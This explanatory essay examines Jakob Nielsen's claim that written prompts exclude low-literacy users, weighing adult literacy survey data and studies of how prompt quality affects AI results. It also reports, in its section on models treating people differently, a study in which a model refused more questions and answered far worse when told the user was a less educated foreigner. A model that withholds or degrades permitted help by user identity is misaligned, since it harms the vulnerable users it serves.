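# Jakob Nielsen's "articulation barrier" critique of prompt-based AI interfaces

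## Nielsen's argument that written prompts exclude many users

The articulation barrier is the gap between what a user needs from an AI system and what the user manages to tell it. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen named it in May 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out, when most people encountered generative AI as an empty text box. Users of such systems have to state their request in a prompt, usually a written one. Nielsen objected that this excludes many people, because putting a need into words is hard and, by his estimate, about half the adults in rich countries write too poorly to do it well.

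Nielsen had by then spent forty years making computers easier to use. Designers know him best for his ten usability heuristics, a checklist for finding faults in an interface, and for Nielsen Norman Group, the consultancy he founded with Donald Norman in 1998. He retired from the firm in March 2023 and started UX Tigers ("UX" stands for user experience), where he made his case against prompts in two essays published four days apart.

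### Three ways of using a computer

Nielsen's earlier essay, *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (20 May 2023), is mostly history. In it, he sorts computing into three paradigms according to what the user has to give the machine.

Under batch processing, from about 1945, users wrote out the complete workflow in advance, often as a deck of punched cards. They handed it to a data center and typically came back the next morning for a printout. A small error in the deck could result in no output or meaningless output, and getting a batch right commonly took several days.

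Command-based interaction arrived around 1964, when time-sharing let user and computer take turns. The user gives one command, looks at the result and decides on the next. Nielsen counts typing and clicking as the same paradigm. Nielsen (2026) writes in *UX Roundup* that people first wrote their commands as words, in systems like Unix and DOS, and later issued them by clicking icons and choosing from menus. The graphical user interface (GUI), a screen with visible menus, buttons and sliders, made commands much easier to find, but the user still had to work out the steps. Nielsen points out that users don't need a fully specified goal at the start, because they can look at a result after every command.

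Nielsen calls the newest paradigm intent-based outcome specification, in which the user describes the desired result and leaves the steps to the computer. As an example, he asked Bing Image Creator for a pulp science-fiction magazine cover with a space-suited cowboy, a planet without air and a pair of red moons, and got four candidates in a few seconds. He estimates that the same job would have taken hundreds of commands in Photoshop in 2021.

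Nielsen did not like the space suits, though. He had thought about the moons when writing his prompt, but not about the cut of the suits. Another round with the AI might have fixed them, but he thought the tools of 2023 supported such revisions poorly, and he doubted that "interaction" was the right word for what he had been doing. A prompt is more like a deck of punched cards than a menu, because the user has to think of everything that matters beforehand.

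The user still has to tell the computer what they want. Nielsen contrasts this with a car that unlocks when the driver pulls the door handle. The driver specifies nothing, because they would pull the handle anyway. With a voice-operated car, the driver would have to say that the door should open. That is trivial to put into words, but a magazine cover or a business report is much harder to describe. Nielsen observes in *Aided Prompt Understanding* that people used to have to know which commands to use and now have to be able to articulate what they want.

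### From reading scores to ChatGPT

The essay of 24 May, *The Articulation Barrier* (2023), turns that observation into a claim about how many people are left out. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Systems such as ChatGPT take requests as prose, so a user must be able to write prose that describes an outcome.
2. About half the adults in rich countries read poorly, judging by the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), a test of reading, numeracy and problem solving run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.
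3. Writing new descriptive prose is harder than reading what somebody else has written.
4. So at least half of these adults cannot use ChatGPT well.

Only Nielsen's claim about reading is based on extensive measurement. He says he could find no large international study of writing skills, so he used reading as a stand-in. He "suspects" that low-articulation users, his term for people who may know what they want but struggle to express it in writing, outnumber poor readers, but he calls low articulation a "new and unstudied concept."

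Nielsen's step from reading to writing is plausible, but it needs more support than he gives it. Writing is harder than reading, but his estimate is a minimum only if the people who fall short on the reading test also write too poorly to use a chatbot. They probably often do when the task is a long descriptive brief, but a request for a packing list takes one line, which someone can produce even if they write badly by any school standard. Nobody had established how well a person must write before ChatGPT becomes useful, so there was no cut-off to compare the population's skills with. The argument also assumes that a poorly written prompt gets a poor result, a premise missing from the list. Nielsen's main evidence for it was the rise of prompt engineering, the work of finding the wording that gets good results, and he himself described this as a small piece of evidence.

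Nielsen also expects that less than 20% of people in the United States, Northern Europe and East Asia are articulate enough in writing to make advanced use of these systems, and his best guess is 10%. He does not define advanced use or derive either figure from data. Combined with his claim about half the population, these estimates imply that perhaps 30 to 40% of people can use ChatGPT adequately but not in advanced ways. Two years later, in *Prompt Augmentation* (2025), Nielsen gave a figure of 5% for people with extraordinarily strong literacy. He uses it to describe who gains an advantage from prose interfaces, so it does not replace his guess of 10%.

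Nielsen's confidence changed more than his evidence did. On 20 May he thought it "likely" that half the population was not articulate enough to get good results. By 24 May he was writing "for sure", in an essay where he also described his analysis as early and coarse. He rightly asked for detailed studies of people with different literacy skills doing real business tasks with AI. He guessed that the remedy would be a hybrid interface combining free-form requests in ordinary language with visible controls.

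Nielsen argued that nobody else had raised the problem because most analyses of AI came from academics and journalists, whose professions require high literacy and who easily mistake themselves for typical users. Usability specialists have an old slogan against this mistake, "you ≠ user". He added that technologists had done almost all the work on the new tools, with hardly any user experience professionals involved. This reasonably explains how a real barrier could go unnoticed, but it is weak evidence that the barrier is large, since commentators would have been just as silent about a small one.

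### Weak writing and unclear needs

In the May essay, Nielsen says that even highly literate people find it difficult to articulate their needs in writing. He gives the example of a department head in a big company who wants to automate a tedious procedure and takes a list of specifications to the IT department. Citing decades of enterprise software development, he puts the chance that IT delivers software that does what the department needs at "close to nil". He argues that people cannot state their needs accurately in a specification document, and that the same is true of prompts.

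The department head writes well enough, and the readers are human colleagues who know the company, but the department head has not worked out what the software should do in every case, and perhaps cannot until there is something to try. The essay uses the term "articulation barrier" for both this problem and weak writing, although the two are different.

Researchers could in principle measure what percentage of adults have weak writing skills by testing a sample and setting a cut-off. Unclear needs, however, affect everyone, including professors of literature, and how badly depends mostly on the task. The example of the department head therefore does not support the figure of one half. If anything, it counts against using literacy scores to measure the barrier, because good literacy does not prevent the failure it describes.

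The two difficulties also call for different help. Speaking instead of typing, or using software that tidies up a rough request, may help someone who knows what they want but writes badly. Neither does much for someone who has not yet decided what they want, so a designer who treats every disappointing prompt as a wording problem will build the wrong thing for many users.

Researchers face the same ambiguity. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) measured low articulation in 16,447 real prompts from people seeking advice. About one in six prompts in their largest collection were long but contained little information. But as the researchers stress, a chat log records the prompt and the reply, not what the user wanted. A vague prompt may therefore come from someone who knows what they want but struggles to put it into words, or from a fluent writer who is unsure what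 they want.

The comparison with enterprise software is somewhat unfair to chatbots. A department may wait months for its program, and by then changes are expensive, whereas a chatbot user sees a draft within seconds and can ask for another. This restores part of what command-based interaction offered, the chance to find the goal along the way. But users usually have to put their corrections into words too. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give chatbots poor feedback, one participant could see that the system had misplaced elements of a visualization but found it difficult to say so verbally. Nielsen describes the same problem with video, where film professionals have terms like "boom shot" and "pullback dolly shot" but a person who just wants a few clips for YouTube does not. That person may know exactly what they want and write well, but they lack the specialist vocabulary,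 which a general literacy test would not measure.

### The delivery gap

By 2025 most discussion of AI's usability concerned what happens after the user submits a prompt. Nielsen named this the "delivery gap", the distance between the intent a user has expressed and the result the AI returns. His main example is hallucinations, where the AI makes up information. The articulation barrier comes earlier, between the need and the request. In one of his illustrations, a user wants a statue of a discus thrower. She first has to describe it to the AI, which then has to produce what she described. The result can be wrong even if her description was perfect, and if she left something out, a faithful result will still disappoint her.

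When an answer is unsatisfactory, it is hard for users to tell whether their prompt omitted something important or the model handled a good prompt badly. Either explanation could apply to one student in *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026), who complained that the system did not understand despite a very detailed description. Of the students who commented on their difficulties, 40% mentioned this kind of mismatch between prompt and intent. Only 12.8% of all respondents commented, so the figure is weak evidence about students in general, but it does suggest that a university education does not always prevent the problem.

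Nielsen's 2025 definitions do not resolve the earlier ambiguity. He defines the barrier as the gap between what users truly need and what they can make explicit, which covers unclear needs as well as weak writing. But he describes low-articulation users as people who may have clear intentions and struggle to write them down. His definition of the barrier therefore covers more people than the group he counts when he estimates its size.

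Nielsen comes closest to separating poor literacy from difficulty articulating needs when he discusses speech. He thinks talking to an AI probably lowers the barrier somewhat, because the system can piece together what a user wants from several half-formed attempts, and people who write poorly can usually make themselves understood in conversation. But users find it hard to articulate exactly what they need even when speaking, and that remaining difficulty is not a literacy problem.

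### What Nielsen changed in 2026

Nielsen repeated the core claim almost unchanged in *Intent by Discovery* on 26 March 2026. He argued that about half the population in rich countries has low literacy, that writing is harder than reading, that prose interfaces favor a small and very literate minority, and that prompt engineering advice proves these interfaces fail. He again used the United States and Germany as examples. Nearly three years earlier he had noted that he had no measurements of writing, and he still offered none.

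Nielsen also argues that an interface is unusable, even if the model writes fluently, when people must explain in every session how they like things done, which limits always apply and how much risk they accept. This affects good writers too, because they have to repeat even a clear explanation in the next session.

He also spelled out what a complete request contains. A usable intent, Nielsen writes, has at least a desired outcome, the constraints on acceptable behavior, and a limit on what the system may do by itself. "Plan my Chicago trip" is a perfectly clear sentence that leaves out the budget, the meetings that cannot move, and whether the AI may buy tickets or only prepare options. Omissions like the last one cost more as AI takes on more of the work. In October 2026 Nielsen distinguished systems that answer questions from agents that finish assigned jobs and from always-on agents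 that start work on their own. (These are styles of using AI, and should not be confused with his three paradigms.)

The larger change is one of emphasis, since Nielsen in effect treats unclear needs as a separate problem, which the 2023 essay had not done. In March he listed the articulation barrier among short-term problems, and criticized the usual aids to prompting for assuming that users have a specific intent and lack only the vocabulary. For the long term he proposed "intent by discovery", in which people find out what they want by reacting to alternatives that the AI offers.

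Nielsen could soon cite *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), in which Alex Bäuerle, Adam Connors and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people using AlphaEvolve, a system that generates and tests large numbers of programs in search of better mathematical constructions. Nielsen reports in *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects* that eleven outside mathematicians used it for about three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. They tended to start from an intuition, look at what the system produced from it, discover that their measure of success was wrong or incomplete, and try again. One deliberately spent little time on the initial description, expecting it to be easier to look at the system's guess and correct it.

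Nielsen extends the finding to complex knowledge work in general, although it is based on eleven expert mathematicians working on research problems, a very different situation from an office worker asking for a letter. His business example is more familiar. A manager who tells an AI agent to "improve customer retention" may mean fewer cancellations, longer loyalty, more subscription revenue this quarter or less annoyance for customers, and the agent could do useful or harmful work depending on which the manager meant. The instruction is grammatical, but Nielsen argues that the manager needs a better grasp of the task, the system, the constraints and what would count as success.

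## Estimating how many people would struggle to write a prompt

It is easier to estimate how many people write poorly than how many are unclear about what they need. An estimate of weak writers requires choosing a survey and a cut-off score, correcting for skills the survey does not test, and deciding whose skills matter for the tool. Nielsen's figure of one half depends mostly on the cut-off.

### The survey and its levels

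PIAAC was a sound choice of survey for Nielsen's estimate. Its interviewers visit people at home and give them tasks to do, so it does not rely on people's own opinion of how well they read. Nielsen used results collected from 2012 to 2017 and complained about how slowly they had come out. Results from a new round, covering 31 countries and economies, followed in December 2024.

PIAAC scores literacy from 0 to 500 and divides the scale into levels. The descriptions in the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* give a fair idea of what separates them:

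- **Level 1** (176 to 225 points): people understand short texts and can find a piece of information when the question points to it plainly. Nielsen's example is the telephone number to call in a job ad. People below Level 1 manage sentences and very short paragraphs.
- **Level 2** (226 to 275): people can find their way through longer texts and simple websites, make small inferences, and consider more than one criterion when choosing or producing an answer. They could search a college's website for an evening course that costs less than $200.
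- **Level 3** (276 to 325): people can connect information across dense or lengthy texts, ignore what is irrelevant and compare sources that disagree. They could read several conflicting reviews of a dishwasher and work out which to believe.

(The course and the dishwasher illustrate the OECD's descriptions and are not questions from the test.)

PIAAC doesn't survey people over 65. Their absence matters little for office software but more for a consumer chatbot, since people aged 55 to 65 already score lower on average than younger adults.

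### Half of adults, or a quarter

Nielsen counts everyone at Level 2 or below as a low-literacy user. He considers Level 3 the first at which people can "truly read and work with text." The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the survey in the United States, sets the cutoff one level lower. Its *Adult Literacy in the United States* (2019) defines low English literacy as Level 1 or below and counts people at Level 2 among those with "mid or high" literacy.

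The table shows the estimate for each cut-off. The 2017 figures come from NCES's *Highlights of PIAAC 2017 U.S. Results*, and the 2023 figures come from the OECD's *Percentage of adults who performed at each proficiency level in literacy*.

| Adults aged 16 to 65 | Level 1 or below (low literacy for NCES) | Level 2 | Level 3 or above | Level 2 or below (low literacy for Nielsen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
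| United States, 2017 | 19% | about 33% | 48% | 52% |
| United States, 2023 | 27.6% | 28.5% | 43.9% | 56.1% |
| Germany, 2023 | 22.5% | 27.6% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Japan, 2023 | 10.4% | 23.9% | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| OECD average, 2023 | 26.1% | 31.4% | 42.6% | 57.5% |

"Half" matches the US data if Level 2 counts as low literacy, but is about twice the measured share if it does not. More precise testing would not settle which cut-off to use. The sampling error on each US share is about one percentage point, while moving the cut-off by one level changes the answer by 28.5 points.

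The newer data show slightly more low literacy than Nielsen's. The US share rose from 52% to 56%, Japan's rose from a quarter to about a third, and Germany's stayed at half. Under the stricter definition, the US share rose much more, from 19% to 28%, because Level 2 shrank while the levels below it grew. NCES commissioner Peggy Carr calls this a "dwindling middle" in *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024).

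Some of the change comes from differences in how the survey was done. The earlier round left out people who could not speak the language well enough to be interviewed. In 2023, these people filled in a short "doorstep" questionnaire in their own language, and a statistical model estimated their scores from details such as age and schooling. Excluding them lowers Germany's 2023 share at Level 1 or below from 22.5% to 20.4%, still above the 17.8% recorded in 2012, according to the University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in Germany* (2025). Excluding them hardly changes the US share. The OECD also changed how it scores the weakest readers, and advises caution about trends in groups with many of them.

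Other organisations draw the line in a similar place to Nielsen's cut-off for prompts. ProLiteracy (2025), a US literacy charity, associates reaching Level 3 with better economic, social and educational outcomes. *The Average American Reader Needs You to Write (Even More) Clearly* (2020), from the US government's digital.gov site, advises writers to assume that at least half their audience needs help. This is sensible advice because a text that is simpler than necessary does little harm, but it is not evidence that half the audience would be unable to ask a question.

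By contrast, the American Institutes for Research describes Level 2 as "basic functional proficiency" in *Highlights From the U.S. PIAAC Cycle 2 Results*. The OECD, in *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, groups Levels 2 and 3 as medium skills, which it considers enough to function independently in work, training and daily life. Neither organization had chatbots in mind, but people at Level 2 can handle more than one criterion at once, which is much of what an everyday prompt requires. For example, "Suggest a dinner for six, no nuts, under an hour" has three constraints. Nielsen's stricter standard is easier to defend for a long software specification.

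### From reading to writing

None of these percentages measures writing. PIAAC defines literacy as accessing, understanding, evaluating and reflecting on written texts, and does not ask people to compose prose. Nielsen's assumption that weak readers write at least as badly therefore has to be checked against other data.

Germany's LEO survey, which Anke Grotlüschen's team at the University of Hamburg ran in 2010 and 2018, covers both skills. The 2018 round tested about 7,000 adults and found low literacy in 12.1% of the population they represented, or 6.2 million people, according to *Low literacy endangers participation opportunities* (2022), a summary by the German education research institute LIfBi. The share in 2010 was 14.5%, according to the German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2019).

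That is about a quarter of the half that Nielsen estimates, but the two numbers refer to different degrees of difficulty. LEO sorts people into "Alpha Levels", which are unrelated to PIAAC's levels. The University of Hamburg (2022) counts Alpha Levels 1 to 3 as low literacy. People at Alpha Level 3 can read and write single sentences but not even short connected texts. Somebody who cannot write three connected sentences will certainly struggle to write a chatbot prompt for a business report.

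One level up, at Alpha Level 4, people make conspicuous spelling mistakes even in common words. They made up another 25.9% of working-age adults in 2010, according to *Weltalphabetisierungstag am 8. September* (2015), a fact sheet from the German education ministry (BMBF). Adding them to that year's 14.5% gives about 40%, not far from Nielsen's estimate. But they should be included only if misspelled prompts get noticeably worse answers.

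The LEO figure depends on a disputed cut-off, and ranges from 12% of German adults to perhaps 40%. LEO does make it hard to argue that half of German adults cannot write a short connected text, which is one reading of Nielsen's claim. But it did not test the skill Nielsen cares about, which is describing a result well enough for somebody else to produce it.

*Participation and Independence with Low Literacy* (Buddeberg, Dutz and colleagues, 2023) used the 2018 data to look for areas of life from which adults with low literacy are excluded. It did not find exclusion from online writing, but it did find differences in how well people understood information and could judge whether to trust it. This does not disprove the articulation barrier, because people who write online may not write well. But it suggests that a chatbot's reply, which can run to several paragraphs and contain mistakes, may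 be a bigger obstacle than the empty text box. Nielsen's Level 3 cut-off, which concerns comparing and evaluating longer texts, fits checking an answer better than asking for one.

### People who write better in another language

PIAAC tests people in the official languages of their country, or sometimes in a widely spoken minority language. In the United States, the test is only in English. A recent immigrant who writes excellent Spanish may therefore score at Level 1 but still be able to write a prompt in Spanish, which chatbots accept.

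NCES put 43.0 million US adults in its low-literacy group in 2012/14, including 8.2 million who couldn't take the test because of a language barrier or a disability. Among those who did take it, people born outside the United States made up 34% of low scorers but 15% of all adults. In 2023, 31% of US low scorers had a native language other than English, according to the University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States*. In Germany, 45% of low scorers had a native language other than German.

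If all of these people could write a good prompt in their native language, the share of adults who are at Level 1 or below and would still struggle would fall from 27% to about 19% in the United States and from 20% to about 11% in Germany (excluding the doorstep cases in both countries). This is the largest correction the data allow at that cut-off. The true correction is certainly smaller, because some immigrants had little schooling anywhere, and some people who grew up speaking Spanish at home went to school in English and write English better.

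According to the OECD, about 31% of the doorstep group had education beyond secondary school, which suggests that the problem for many was English or Danish rather than literacy. But an unusually high share had very little formal education, so others may have struggled with literacy too. In the OECD's *Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*, immigrants whose parents were also born abroad averaged 247 points if they spoke the host country's language at home and 229 if they did not, which put them 19 and 38 points behind native-born adults. Language could explain much of the difference between the two groups, though people who speak the local language at home have probably also lived in the country longer.

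Prompting in another language is also only a partial solution for someone who needs the result in English. A job applicant can describe their experience in Spanish and get an English cover letter, but they may not be able to check it.

### Adjusting for who uses the tool

Nielsen was mainly interested in business users, and noted that PIAAC's youngest participants are a poor match for them. Education makes a bigger difference. On average across OECD countries, 13% of adults aged 25 to 64 with a tertiary qualification score below Level 2, compared with 61% of those who did not finish upper secondary school. The estimate for a tool used by lawyers should therefore differ from the estimate for a benefits website.

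Only 60% of people with a tertiary qualification reach Level 3, so Nielsen's cut-off classes the other 40% as low-literacy users. This could mean that prose interfaces fail even educated people, or that his cut-off is too strict for prompts. The second explanation seems likelier for everyday requests.

Counting only employed adults lowers the estimate modestly. In the 2023 US data, 59% of low scorers had jobs, which implies that about 22% of employed adults score at Level 1 or below, compared with 27% of all adults. The share varies more by type of job. Figures derived from the Hamburg tables suggest that low scorers make up roughly 13% of people in skilled occupations, such as managers, professionals and technicians, and about half of those in elementary jobs such as cleaning.

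For a company building an internal tool, the relevant figure is the one for its own staff. But a count of current users is the wrong basis for judging Nielsen's claim that chatbots exclude people, because it leaves out anyone who tried a chatbot and gave up.

### Nielsen's smaller figures

Nielsen's "half" is based on survey data. His figures for advanced use, under 20% and most likely 10%, are guesses, though not unreasonable ones. He describes literacy Levels 4 and 5 as academic-level reading, and in 2023, 13% of adults in the US, 14% in Germany and 12% across the OECD scored at one of these levels.

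The match does not hold in the other regions he named. If advanced use required Level 4, his ceiling of 20% would be too low for Japan, where 23% of adults reach that level, and far too low for Finland, where 35% do. In Korea, only 6% do. The top 5%, whom he described in 2025 as having extraordinarily strong literacy, do not correspond to any PIAAC level. In the United States, 1.4% of adults are at Level 5.

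### A range for 1,000 US adults

Of every 1,000 US adults aged 16 to 65, about 276 scored at Level 1 or below in 2023, 285 at Level 2 and 439 at Level 3 or above.

The high estimate is that about 560 people would struggle to write a useful prompt. It assumes that everybody above Level 2, and nobody else, writes well enough, and that being able to use another language doesn't help anyone. It uses Nielsen's method with newer data.

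The low estimate is about 190. It assumes that only people at Level 1 or below struggle, and that everyone in that group whose native language is not English can write a good prompt in their native language. If the tool accepts only English, the estimate goes back up to about 280.

The true number could be outside the range of 190 to 560. Many people at Level 1 could probably type a one-line request, and if the task needs no more than that, the number could fall towards the 115 who score below Level 1. Some people at Level 3 would also struggle to write a long business brief. For ordinary requests, the lower half of the range is more plausible, since people at Level 2 can keep several conditions in mind. Most of the gap between 190 and 560 comes from the 285 people at Level 2, whom Nielsen counts as low-literacy users and NCES does not.

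## Checking whether poor writing leads to poor results

Nielsen's argument assumes that weak writing gets people worse results from AI. His main evidence for this in 2023 was that prompt engineering had become a job.

### The rise and fall of the prompt engineer

Nielsen reasoned that if companies were paying prompt engineers to find the right wording, ordinary users could not be getting good results by themselves. He compared prompt engineers to the specialists who once searched large databases of medical research or legal cases on other people's behalf. After Google arrived, anybody could search. Nielsen wanted AI tools to become easier to use in the same way, and warned readers who were considering prompt engineering not to count on a long career in it.

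Nielsen was right about prompt engineering as a career. In May 2025 he quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the role, which had paid up to $200,000, was "basically obsolete", and added "I told you so." Searches for prompt engineering roles on the jobs site Indeed had already peaked in April 2023, a month before his warning, according to Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*.

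The job may have disappeared because models became easy to prompt, which would mean the articulation barrier fell. But employers may instead have started expecting everyone to write prompts, which would spread the burden to people who may be worse at it.

The press reports support both explanations. Fore mostly credits better models, which interpret requests more reliably and can respond to unclear ones with a question, but also describes prompting as a skill that all workers now need. Crouse (2025), in *Forget Prompt Engineering*, likewise reports that AI had become easy to prompt and that companies were training staff in every kind of job to use it. She adds that firms were hiring cautiously in an uncertain economy, a factor unrelated to usability. Neither reporter had data on how well ordinary staff write prompts.

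Nielsen said in 2025 that AI use had gone from a rare skill to something all staff are expected to do. That fits his 2026 view that the barrier still exists, but it differs from what happened with Google, where the specialists became unnecessary because the tool improved. An Indeed economist also told Fore that the job title never really took off. Because few people ever held the job, its existence and its disappearance are both weak evidence about the barrier.

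### From prompts to context files

By 2026 some expert users were putting little effort into their prompts. Nielsen Norman Group's *Context Libraries*, published in October, describes people from various industries who use Anthropic's Claude every day. They casually dictated most of their prompts and spent more effort on context files, which hold background knowledge and procedures for an AI agent to consult.

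The agent can type these files, but the user has to decide what to keep, where to put it and when to update it. Even the experts struggled with this. Each had improvised a system, mostly from social media posts and experiments, and files became outdated or went missing. Nielsen Norman Group, which sells a course on the subject, expects these problems to be worse for people who know less about AI. That is plausible, but its study included only experts.

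Even with dictation and context files, someone has to work out which facts and rules the agent needs, and that takes judgment more than writing skill.

### Missing facts cost more than rough wording

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial from the University of Oxford, is the most informative study of real users. In the trial, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of everyday medical situations. They had to name the conditions that might be relevant and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

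When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Chatbot users did about as well as the control group at choosing care.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, averaged over the three models. So of the 60 points between the models' score and the users' score, about 26 were lost because the right answer never came up, and at least 34 because users did not include it in their final answer. Choosing the right condition was not easy, since the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average and only about a third of these were correct.

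The researchers also read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later.

This is a failure of articulation, but probably not mainly of writing. Participants had the facts in front of them but often did not know which ones mattered. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for this reason. The models also caused some failures. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The trial's results therefore reflect both participants' subject knowledge and the models' behavior, and the main results do not separate weak writers from strong ones. The trial also used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

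To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to keep the facts the same. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite medical exam questions in the style of different users, while keeping every clinical fact and all the answer options. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, got 82.4% right in the low-literacy version and 83.4% when the original question came with expert instructions on how to reason. This was the only significant difference between any two versions.

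A loss of one question in a hundred is tiny compared with the losses in the Oxford trial. The comparison is rough, because Jin and colleagues used a newer model and multiple-choice questions, but it suggests that leaving facts out does far more damage than stating them plainly.

A prompt's style matters more when the user is asking for a piece of writing. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese prompts for writing tasks and had a model translate them into English of varying quality, from very poor to excellent. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models. Misspellings in a prompt mostly did not reappear in the answer, but weak organization and vocabulary did. Improving one aspect of a prompt's English by one level on a four-level scale raised the answer's overall quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five.

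Going from the worst level to the best on one aspect therefore adds 0.12 to 0.42 points, and someone weak in several aspects loses more. Zhou and colleagues call the effect substantial. It is large enough to matter for a job application, but far from making the tool unusable. They looked only at the first reply, so they did not measure how much of the loss a user could recover by asking again.

Of all these studies, theirs comes closest to isolating writing skill. It is also evidence against counting all the German adults who misspell even common words as shut out. But *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites research from 2023 in which typos and grammatical errors cut performance by roughly 20 to 33%. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) still found consistent losses in both large and small models. According to *Individual and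 Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026), typos and non-native English together reduce performance more than either does alone, though how much more depends on the task.

Jin and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both used prompts that a model had written to imitate weaker writers. This is a serious limitation, because when the Oxford researchers also ran their test with simulated users, these did much better than the real participants. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Prompts that imitate weak writing but keep all the facts probably miss much of what goes wrong when weak writers type their own.

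### When the model treats people differently

A person can also get a worse answer to a well-written question because of who the model is told they are. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked three models the same multiple-choice questions, adding a short biography of the supposed user before each one. Claude Opus answered 95.6% of science questions correctly with no biography, and 69.3% when the biography described an Iranian with little education. GPT-4's score changed by less than one percentage point. Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography.

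This design isolates the models' behavior because the question never changed. The biographies were caricatures, few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way, and all three models are now old. But a chatbot that remembers its users may have similar information about them, and helping those users write better prompts would not solve the problem.

### Simple prompts get simple answers

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the prompts and the replies in a million conversations from November 2025. The average for prompts was strongly correlated with the average for replies, at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states. They take this as a sign that how people prompt determines how effective the AI can be.

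The correlation does not establish that poor writing leads to poor results. It compares averages for whole countries and states, not individuals, and people who write sophisticated prompts are often asking about more complicated things. A plain question can be answered well in plain language. By Claude's own assessment, it succeeded at 70% of tasks whose prompts needed less than a high school education to understand, and at 66% of tasks with college-level prompts. These figures do not separate the effects of writing skill, subject knowledge and model behavior.

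Weak readers may even be better off with a reply written at the level of their prompt. In *AI Generates Complex Text, Challenging Many Readers* (2023), Nielsen found that chatbots typically wrote at a 12th-grade level or above, although he recommends 8th grade for a broad audience. ChatGPT explained Viking fortresses at a 16th-grade level, which suits good college graduates. When he asked it for a biography at an 8th-grade level, it wrote one at a 10th-grade level. Replies like these are hard to read for the same people who struggle to write prompts.

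In the Anthropic data, replies took an average of 12.2 years of schooling to understand, the same as prompts and still well above 8th grade. For help with everyday life, prompts took 9.1 years and replies 9.4. Nielsen used a readability formula and Anthropic used Claude's estimates, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but replies now seem to follow the user's level fairly closely.

### Practice, and knowing what to ask for

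*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) summarizes studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that novices underestimate how much they have to specify and conclude too much from a single success. For *Expanding the Generative AI Design Space through Structured Prompting and Multimodal Interfaces* (2025), Karnatak, Zeng and colleagues interviewed six small business owners who had a strong feeling for their brand but could not put it into a prompt. They lacked the vocabulary of design, not literacy. One asked for something funny, found that this was "quite subjective", and had to edit the result heavily.

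Practice seems to help. Anthropic (2026) reports that more experienced users are more likely to get a successful response, and the trade site PPC Land puts the difference at 10%. Some of this may be a selection effect, since people who get poor results tend to stop using the tool.

### Evidence against a large barrier

More than a billion people use AI, which would be surprising if using it required rare literary skill. This is evidence against Nielsen's strongest wording but not against his estimate of one half, because a billion people is a small enough share of humanity that they could all be good writers.

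Figures by education are more useful. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, in which about 85% of graduates had used a chatbot in the past year, compared with 71% of everyone else. That is a real gap, but most people without a degree had still used one. The sample inflates both figures, since people volunteered for an online survey and 69% of them were graduates. The survey also doesn't measure how well people use chatbots, and 40% cited a lack of competence as a key obstacle.

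In 2023, the year he named the barrier, Nielsen also publicized findings that AI helps less skilled workers most, in an article titled *AI Vastly Improves Productivity for Business Users and Reduces Skill Gaps*. This can be true even if AI favors people who write well, because someone can be bad at a job and still write well enough to prompt, and studies of office workers don't include people who write too poorly to hold an office job.

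AI can also help with the writing itself. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025) compared how well laypeople and user experience experts described software they would like to have, a task close to the one Nielsen's department head failed at. Laypeople wrote 14 of the 25 best-rated descriptions, 12 of them with an AI writing assistant, but the study could not show that the assistant raised quality overall.

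### A test that a design team could run

None of these studies sorted real people by how well they write, gave them the same task and compared the results. A design team could do this for its own product.

Suppose the product drafts letters. The team recruits people from the product's intended audience and has each write a short paragraph by hand, which it uses to divide them into weaker and stronger writers. It then gives everyone the same task, to produce a letter asking a landlord to repair a boiler. Participants get the facts from a recorded phone call, so they cannot copy anybody's wording. Half of each group uses a plain text box, and the other half uses whatever aids the team is considering. Raters who do not know who wrote each letter then judge whether it is fit to send.

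The figures below are invented. They show the share of people who end up with a usable letter under three different assumptions.

| Invented results | Weaker writers, text box | Weaker writers, aids | Stronger writers, text box | Stronger writers, aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing is a barrier | 40% | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| The tool is hard for everyone | 45% | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| There is no real problem | 76% | 78% | 78% | 80% |

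If weak writing is a barrier, the gap between the two groups should be large with the text box and shrink when people have the aids. In the top row, it falls from 35 points to 15. If the aids help both groups equally, as in the middle row, they are probably worth having, but weak writing was not the problem.

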